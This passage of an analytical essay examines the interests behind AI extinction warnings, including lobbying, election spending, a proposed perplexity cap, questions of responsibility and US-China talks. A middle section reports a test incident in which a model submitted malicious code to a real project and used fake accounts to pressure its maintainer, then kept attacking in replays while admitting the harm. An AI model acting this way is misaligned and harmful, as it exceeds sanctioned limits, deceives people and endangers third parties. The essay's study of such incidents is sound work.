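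Sacks had interests too. He is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, and he has since launched his own political committee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

He also supported blocking state AI laws, and that campaign bears on the fourth claim in the table. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI rules, including those on biased decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei had opposed the moratorium in the New York Times. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to shield companies from state laws, citing mainly competition with China. The boldest recent attempt to block rules on present harms therefore relied mostly on fear of losing a race with China, and many of its supporters thought the extinction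 warning was nonsense.

### An appeal to the United Nations

On 23 September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman and Amodei also wanted to stop the power of AI from concentrating in any one company or country.

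Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, believed the executives and promised to make control of AI central to Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and new global governance. The day before, President Trump had said that the United States would refuse efforts to control the technology.

The executives' request for rules carried little risk for them, because the United States can veto any Security Council resolution, and a cynic would say they asked there for that reason. But the request also irritated a government that buys their products and decides where they can sell them, so publicity alone does not explain it. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*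 that Bernie Sanders unveiled his proposed ban on superintelligence the same day. Whether executives back enforceable rules at home is a better measure of what they want than a speech in New York.

That month Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing AI didn't mean stopping it (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

### A speed limit and its yardstick

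OpenAI became more specific in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits that all developers would observe. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

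The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

- $N$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text.
- $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$.
- The expression inside the brackets is the model's average *loss*, which falls as its predictions improve.

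If a model always gives the right token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If it gives the right token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit would forbid companies from training models to a perplexity below a certain value.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He then gave three objections, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out with the numbers:

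- **It misses half of training.** Developers first train a model to predict text, then use *reinforcement learning*, in which rewards teach it to solve problems. Loss measures only the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Companies could cheat.** They could change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
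- **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks that stage carries a greater risk of misalignment.

Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor, so his objections may suit the company, though the third doesn't obviously do so. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he acknowledged evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents. A company looking only for an advantage might have accepted a limit that did not cover this work.

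People outside both companies had already found similar weaknesses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that can never produce the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones. The three writers also worry about what they call *overhang*. While the limit held, companies would keep discovering better training methods, which they could use all at once if the limit were lifted or broken. The three still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it.

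Nobody has offered to be that third party. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until they do, the proposal requires nothing of OpenAI. But OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it wants shared rules because of what happens to cautious companies.

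Who would gain from a real limit depends on who is ahead. A licence with high fixed costs hurts small companies most, but a cap on capability stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up. A company that expected to fall behind would therefore like a cap, and so would a leader that was afraid of its own next model. A limit set just above today's best systems would keep a newcomer with a better idea from overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic. The level the companies eventually propose is therefore one way to test for self-interest.

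### The campaigners' money

Wealthy donors, like AI companies, have something to gain from the warning. For about a decade, these donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Moskovitz and another major donor, the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

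In theory, then, these donors could pay for warnings that lead to laws that enrich a company they partly own. Super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums) on the other side accuse the movement of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has given money to MIRI, and both organisations want to stop companies from building superintelligence. If they succeeded, his shares in Anthropic would probably be worth much less. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many people in AI safety may be too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

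The campaigners have recently started paying to reach a wider audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

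Sponsored creators haven't always agreed with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made a sponsored video with ControlAI for his science channel, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The pursuit of attention may distort the message more than sponsorship does. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views. The murder detail came from deep in Anthropic's paper, but wanting more views also gave him a reason to choose the most frightening word available.

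Work on present harms has wealthy backers too. Timnit Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. In November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 a similar coalition pledged $500 million over five years. Those sums cover much more than bias and surveillance, but they make it hard to describe the dispute as one between a rich side and a poor one. Researchers who study present harms also need donors to believe that their problem is urgent. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness in AI, thinks funding for the two rival AI camps has polarised the field and made it harder to get policymakers to attend to civil rights.

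### Leading the Future and Public First

The biggest sums went into the American elections of 2026. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors included Andreessen's firm, a16z, and Greg Brockman and his wife. It aims to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promote them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

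The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). About 42% of it, or $21.3 million, went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

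After that, the AI committees spent more cautiously. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and in late October Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand. It had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported then lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which itself had $20 million of the industry's money, called the result a crushing blow to the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans did badly overall, so the results don't show how much voters cared about AI.

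This spending is the clearest evidence of what people in the industry want, and it shows that they disagree. Anthropic spent money supporting politicians who take the warning seriously, while much of the money from OpenAI's president and investors went to opposing them. Brockman's position is especially hard to explain. In November 2026 he signed an essay saying that every leading company should accept limits on superintelligence, a year after he helped fund a campaign against politicians who were trying to write limits into law. He may prefer federal or international rules to a patchwork of state ones, he may prefer limits that companies set for themselves, or he may have changed his mind.

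The evidence for the four claims is mixed. There is little evidence that the warning itself attracted investment. Companies have used it to ask for rules that would spare their current products, but most resisted the first serious bill it led to. The laws that did pass place few burdens on small firms. Lobbyists fighting rules on present harms have mostly talked about innovation and China. The capture theory fits Anthropic best, but even there the evidence is equally consistent with sincere belief.

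### Why a motive is a reason to look elsewhere

If someone proved that Altman talks about extinction only to make money, the chance of extinction would stay the same. A roofer who wants work may say that a roof is about to collapse and be right. His motive makes his word less useful, so the owner should inspect the roof or ask a surveyor who isn't bidding for the job.

Probability makes this exact. What a statement is worth as evidence depends on how much likelier the speaker is to make it if it's true than if it's false. Take a listener who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous:

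- If the company would call the model dangerous either way, its statement is worthless, and the listener should stay at 5%.
- If the company is 1.5 times as likely to say so when it's true, the listener should move to about 7%.
- If an engineer with nothing to gain is six times as likely to say so when it's true, the listener should move to 24%.

The numbers are only an illustration, but the first case corrects a common mistake. Critics who discover a motive for a warning often conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought, when they have only found a reason to ignore one source. The same applies to investors in AI who call the warning a hoax. Their interest is a reason to give their reassurances little weight, but it doesn't make AI any more dangerous.

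A company's motives are a good guide to which of its claims to check first. If it says a rule is needed to prevent a catastrophe, outsiders can ask whether the rule would cover its own products and whether people with no stake in the company also want it. They can also ask for an independent test of any model the company says is safe enough to release.

That last check is difficult in practice. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR published one such assessment that November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,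 on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. A company would want to keep such details secret whether it feared a race or wanted to win one.

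## Who is held responsible, and who is left out

Even a company with selfish reasons for warning about AI may have a duty to make it safe. Arguments about such duties often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety, a duty he had before anything went wrong. He was responsible for the wreck because his drinking caused it. The courts also held him responsible, meaning that he had to answer for the losses.

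Being responsible for a danger can mean causing it, having a duty to prevent it, or having to pay for the damage. A ship's captain may be responsible for a wreck in all three ways, even if he blames winter storms. With AI, these responsibilities often fall on different people. One company may train a model, another may connect it to customers' accounts, a government may have decided not to require tests, and an insurer may pay for the damage. Showing who caused a danger therefore doesn't settle who must prevent it or who should pay.

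### How the warnings assign the parts

| Version | What causes the danger | Who must prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 extinction statement | "AI" | Everyone, since it is a "global priority" |
| MIRI | A misaligned machine and the laboratories rushing to build it | Governments, through an international halt |
| Michael Nielsen | People who use AI to create dangerous technologies | Whoever controls access to the most dangerous capabilities |
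| Jacob Coxon | Companies racing each other | The companies, by agreement, but not alone |
| The American race story | China | The American government and American companies |
| Timnit Gebru's alternative | Companies that sell faulty systems | Regulators and courts, using existing laws |

Compensation for harm is central only to Gebru's version. Extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate, so people who fear it most have less reason to turn to the courts. But smaller accidents might happen first, and those would leave victims to compensate.

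Talking about "humanity" also affects who is heard. If everyone is equally at risk, nobody has a special claim to be consulted, and engineers, executives and officials can speak for everyone else. The workers who filter violent images out of training data help make AI safer, but they have no role in any of these versions. People denied loans by software appear only in Gebru's version, as possible claimants.

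Leaving groups out of an existential-risk narrative isn't always a mistake, because a warning about one danger doesn't have to cover every other issue. It becomes a mistake when officials consult only the groups that feature in the narrative. British trade unions made roughly this complaint before the Bletchley Park summit.

### Three manifestos on who can act

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for this kind of difference when they compared the manifestos of MIRI, Marc Andreessen and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They used four dimensions:

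- **Vision of the future:** what society will look like, and whether AI is a threat or a solution.
- **Social order and values:** who wins, who loses and what matters most.
- **Role of science and technology:** whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it.
- **Determinism and agency:** whether AI's course is fixed, and who could change it.

A comparison of texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR found that all three describe a future that is nearly fixed unless people make one particular kind of change. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments act together through central controls. Andreessen expects prosperity as long as regulators leave entrepreneurs and markets alone. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless marginalised communities organise and gain power over research.

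Of the three, only DAIR gives affected people a substantial role. They help choose the research problem, share authorship and get paid for taking part, and they can decide that nobody should build a system at all. In MIRI's text most people are potential victims, and in Andreessen's they mainly benefit from what others build.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account fatalistic, which is too strong, because MIRI is calling for a treaty to prevent the disaster it predicts. Their criticism works better as a point about the options MIRI gives its readers. MIRI offers only this remedy and assigns it to a small number of powerful people, so a reader who can't negotiate a treaty may not see what else to do.

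Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their study as a snapshot. It uses one text per camp, so the choice of text matters. Using Joseph Carlsmith's report instead of MIRI's text would have made the future look far less fixed. The three texts also have different purposes. DAIR's sets out how its own researchers should work, while Andreessen's is a creed for a whole civilisation, so leaving out a topic means less in DAIR's text than it would in his. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

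Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to learn from what AI systems actually do, by cataloguing incidents, trying out rules on a small scale and revising them. They point out that procedures for complaints and compensation are underdeveloped. Few AI incidents lead to compensation, and those that do usually fall under other laws, such as intellectual property law. Learning from experience is sensible for harms that people can observe and survive, but Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether it would work for a catastrophe that allows no second attempt.

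### One attack and three culprits

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a small practice network when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way in through real software on the public internet. It submitted harmful code to a project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

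Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts most of the blame on the model, Mythos 5, when it calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Dishonesty is normally a fault in a person. Hart's story also raises the question of whether the captain was sane enough to answer for his actions, and nobody has settled the equivalent question for a model. Mythos 5 also had a possible excuse, because it often stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying.

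Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that excuse by replaying the task in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 details suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

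They think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning" to reach the conclusion that allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

"Dishonesty" therefore fairly describes the model's output. The word is much less useful for assigning responsibility, because a model can't pay damages, and it takes people to retrain it or switch it off.

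Anthropic also called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. That phrase implicates the company, because aligning Claude is Anthropic's job. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Claude's training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Depending on the model, they considered this harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked. The seventh, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays. It also showed more signs of suspecting that someone was testing its alignment, so part of the improvement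 may not carry over to real work.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies AI scheming, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent this behaviour and still can't. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but developers are still responsible, because a company that can't make a system safe can still decide where to use it and whether to build a stronger one.

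AISI, which ran the tests, also had a part in it. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run these agents without restricting their network access.

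The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. AISI accepted part of the blame in its *Incident Report* (2026), admitting that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But it added that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

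AISI's figures help divide the blame. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The six other models together did so in 1 of 79, or about 1%, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough, because later agents reused accounts left behind by earlier ones, and weaker models might have been incapable of such an attack. But no model could have reached a real project without internet access. The model's behaviour and the tester's choices were both necessary, so blaming one doesn't excuse the other.

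Anthropic's emphasis shifted from how people run tests to the model itself. It had described similar break-ins during its own tests as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, according to Forkast. In August, its first response to AISI's disclosure called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its language became harsher in October, after a closer look at what Mythos 5 had done. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic blamed the model to protect itself, since a dishonest model is a defect in its own product.

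Calling an incident an "escape" implies who is to blame. People often use the word for all the incidents of that summer, but Martin points out that their causes differed. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally left tests connected to the internet, and AISI had connected its test on purpose. "Escape" fits only OpenAI's case well. In the others, it suggests that the AI broke through a barrier, when internet access was already open.

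### The student who noticed

Sinan Can Demir, who raised the alarm, had no part in the test. He was a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 summer internships and was looking for software projects to help with, Reuters (2026) reported. He posted a warning that the new code contained malware. Two accounts argued in detail that he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. He checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, whose answer supported his warning, and the project's creator rejected the code.

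Demir thought he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him. AISI's public account credits human vigilance but doesn't name him, perhaps to protect his privacy. Warnings about AI usually cast researchers, executives or governments as the defenders. In this case, the defenders were a student without an internship and the creator of a free program, and neither had agreed to take part.

AISI changed its practices afterwards. By October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and it could then resume most of its evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must keep models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This states the duty to prevent harm well, because it holds the tester to that duty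 even when the fault lies in someone else's model.

Compensation is harder to get because courts mostly award it for damage, so a developer may owe nothing for an attack that fails. Even under a rule like the draft SAFE bill's, Demir would probably have to show that he had lost something. Martin told Scientific American that clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing, but he thought the bigger question was who answers for agents that businesses release into general use. "They're created by humans and they're tasked by humans," he said, so people have to take responsibility.

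Liability also works badly for very large disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage:

- The expected damage is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- The company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion.
- If it considers only its own money, it has no reason to spend more than $5 billion on removing a risk that costs everyone else far more.

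The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. That would make companies pay for some of the risk while they still can. But it would apply only when an accident causes somebody a loss, and the July attack may not qualify.

### Whether engineers should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning", the same term AISI's researchers used for Mythos 5. Unlike Mythos 5, Bengio could recognise the fault as his own and ask others to look for it in themselves.

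Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the outside evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If that is right, conscientious staff can improve a company's precautions without changing the competitive pressure that makes those precautions inadequate.

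The usual reply is that safety-minded staff do more good inside the companies, which would otherwise carry on with people who care less about safety. Insiders also see more of the evidence than outsiders do. Only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts of the July attack, and METR had to leave its most informative evidence out of its November assessment of Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence mattered because he leads that work.

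Which argument is better depends partly on how many people follow Bengio's advice and leave. If one engineer leaves, the company can probably hire someone almost as careful, so the departure does little harm but also puts little pressure on the company. If most of the safety staff left together, the company would struggle to replace them, and it might either slow down or continue with worse protection.

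The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. The project continued without him. He then campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, so leaving affected his public influence far more than it affected the project. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 were still in their jobs when they warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

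Working inside an AI company is most useful for someone who can delay a release or warn the public about a danger. An engineer who can do neither should be more suspicious of the argument for staying, especially if her shares in the company are valuable. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and could benefit from hiring people who leave. It would help if people who stay decided in advance what would make them leave and told someone who would remind them.

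Bengio's appeal also assumes a choice that many people in the industry don't have. A well-known researcher can quickly find another good job, but a contractor who labels violent images for low pay may not be able to. A contractor who refuses the work could lose their home without changing anything at the company.

Besides appealing to individual conscience, Bengio has backed an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and the publication of AI breaches, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. An international regulator would move much of the duty to prevent harm from employees to governments. Publishing breaches would help people like Demir, who found out what he had been arguing with only because AISI told him.

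### The rival country

Governments would have to agree to such a regulator, and many politicians see AI as a contest between countries. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* reports that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race". That wording makes racing sound like something that happens to them. The excuse is stronger when the rival is another country, because a company can then present its speed as national defence.

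President Trump's order of January 2025 declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". Oldenburg and Papyshev think this language treats AI as a zero-sum contest in which regulation looks like a handicap. The race narrative also fits the theory of securitisation better than the 2023 extinction statement does, because it has an antagonist, a nation to protect and sometimes an exceptional measure, such as the new Manhattan Project that an American commission recommended.

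The most persuasive version of the story depends on a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that nobody could resist the country that held it. People can use the same idea to argue for racing or for an agreement. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and score the results from 0 to 100:

- If both hold back, each gets 60.
- If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 100 and the other gets 0.
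- If both race and the winner keeps control, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 0.
- If anyone loses control of the AI, both get 0.

| Chance of losing control | Racing while the rival holds back | Racing while the rival races | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | Race, since 90 is more than 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Hold back, since 60 is more than 50 |

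At 10%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 45 instead of 60. At 50%, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The change comes at 40%, or at 20% if a government scores losing control at minus 100, much worse than losing to its rival.

These scores are invented, and they assume that a race between two countries is no more dangerous than one country racing alone, but they show why the warning can have opposite effects. A minister who believes in a decisive advantage has a reason to hurry if he thinks the risk of losing control is small, and a reason to negotiate if he thinks it is large. In both rows, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because holding back would score 0. A mistaken belief about the rival could therefore start a race that neither country wants, which is why an agreement needs inspections.

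*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The talk alone can make cooperation look naive, and an actual race encourages people to cut corners on safety.

Rotblat's experience is a reason to take this seriously. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but the work continued after that danger had passed. At Anthropic, Coxon had similarly seen exaggerated fear of rivals used as a reason to push on.

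China's aims may also differ from what the race narrative assumes. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese policy as tied to national development and social stability, and less concerned with speculative extinction risks than the Western debate. If so, "a race to superintelligence" may be a poor description of Beijing's goals. That is only partly reassuring, since a country could develop dangerous systems while pursuing ordinary economic growth.

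The race story mostly leaves out everyone except the two governments and their leading companies. A union that wants limits on workplace monitoring can seem to be helping the other side, even if the monitoring does nothing for national security. Countries without a frontier laboratory appear as markets or allies, although a loss of control over AI would affect them too.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

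The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they returned to the subject at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers the September summit. For the November meeting in Shenzhen, the main accounts are *The AI arms race has a new front* by Catherine Thorbecke (2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The reported commitments differ a lot in how firm they are:

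| Meeting | Commitment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement after the summit |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks; no written statement released after the talks included it |

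The September announcement is the most useful, because outsiders can check whether officials set up the channel and use it. "Human control" is much vaguer, so each government could say its own AI is already under control and keep racing. Bessent's claim is more specific, but without a text nobody can tell whether it covers a drone's choice of target, or what counts as being involved.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This wasn't a treaty, and neither side could inspect the other, but because the White House included the promise in its written account of the meeting, a diplomat could quote it if either country seemed to be backing away.

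None of the commitments reported in 2026 limits what companies may build or lets inspectors into a data centre, so they do little to give either country the confidence it would need to hold back. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

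The Chinese government would then want to know who had caused the break-in, who would stop the next one and who would pay the hospital. The July attack had already crossed borders, since a British agency was running an American company's model when a Turkish student in Texas noticed the attack. He would have learned nothing through a channel between two governments unless an official had thought to pass the message on.
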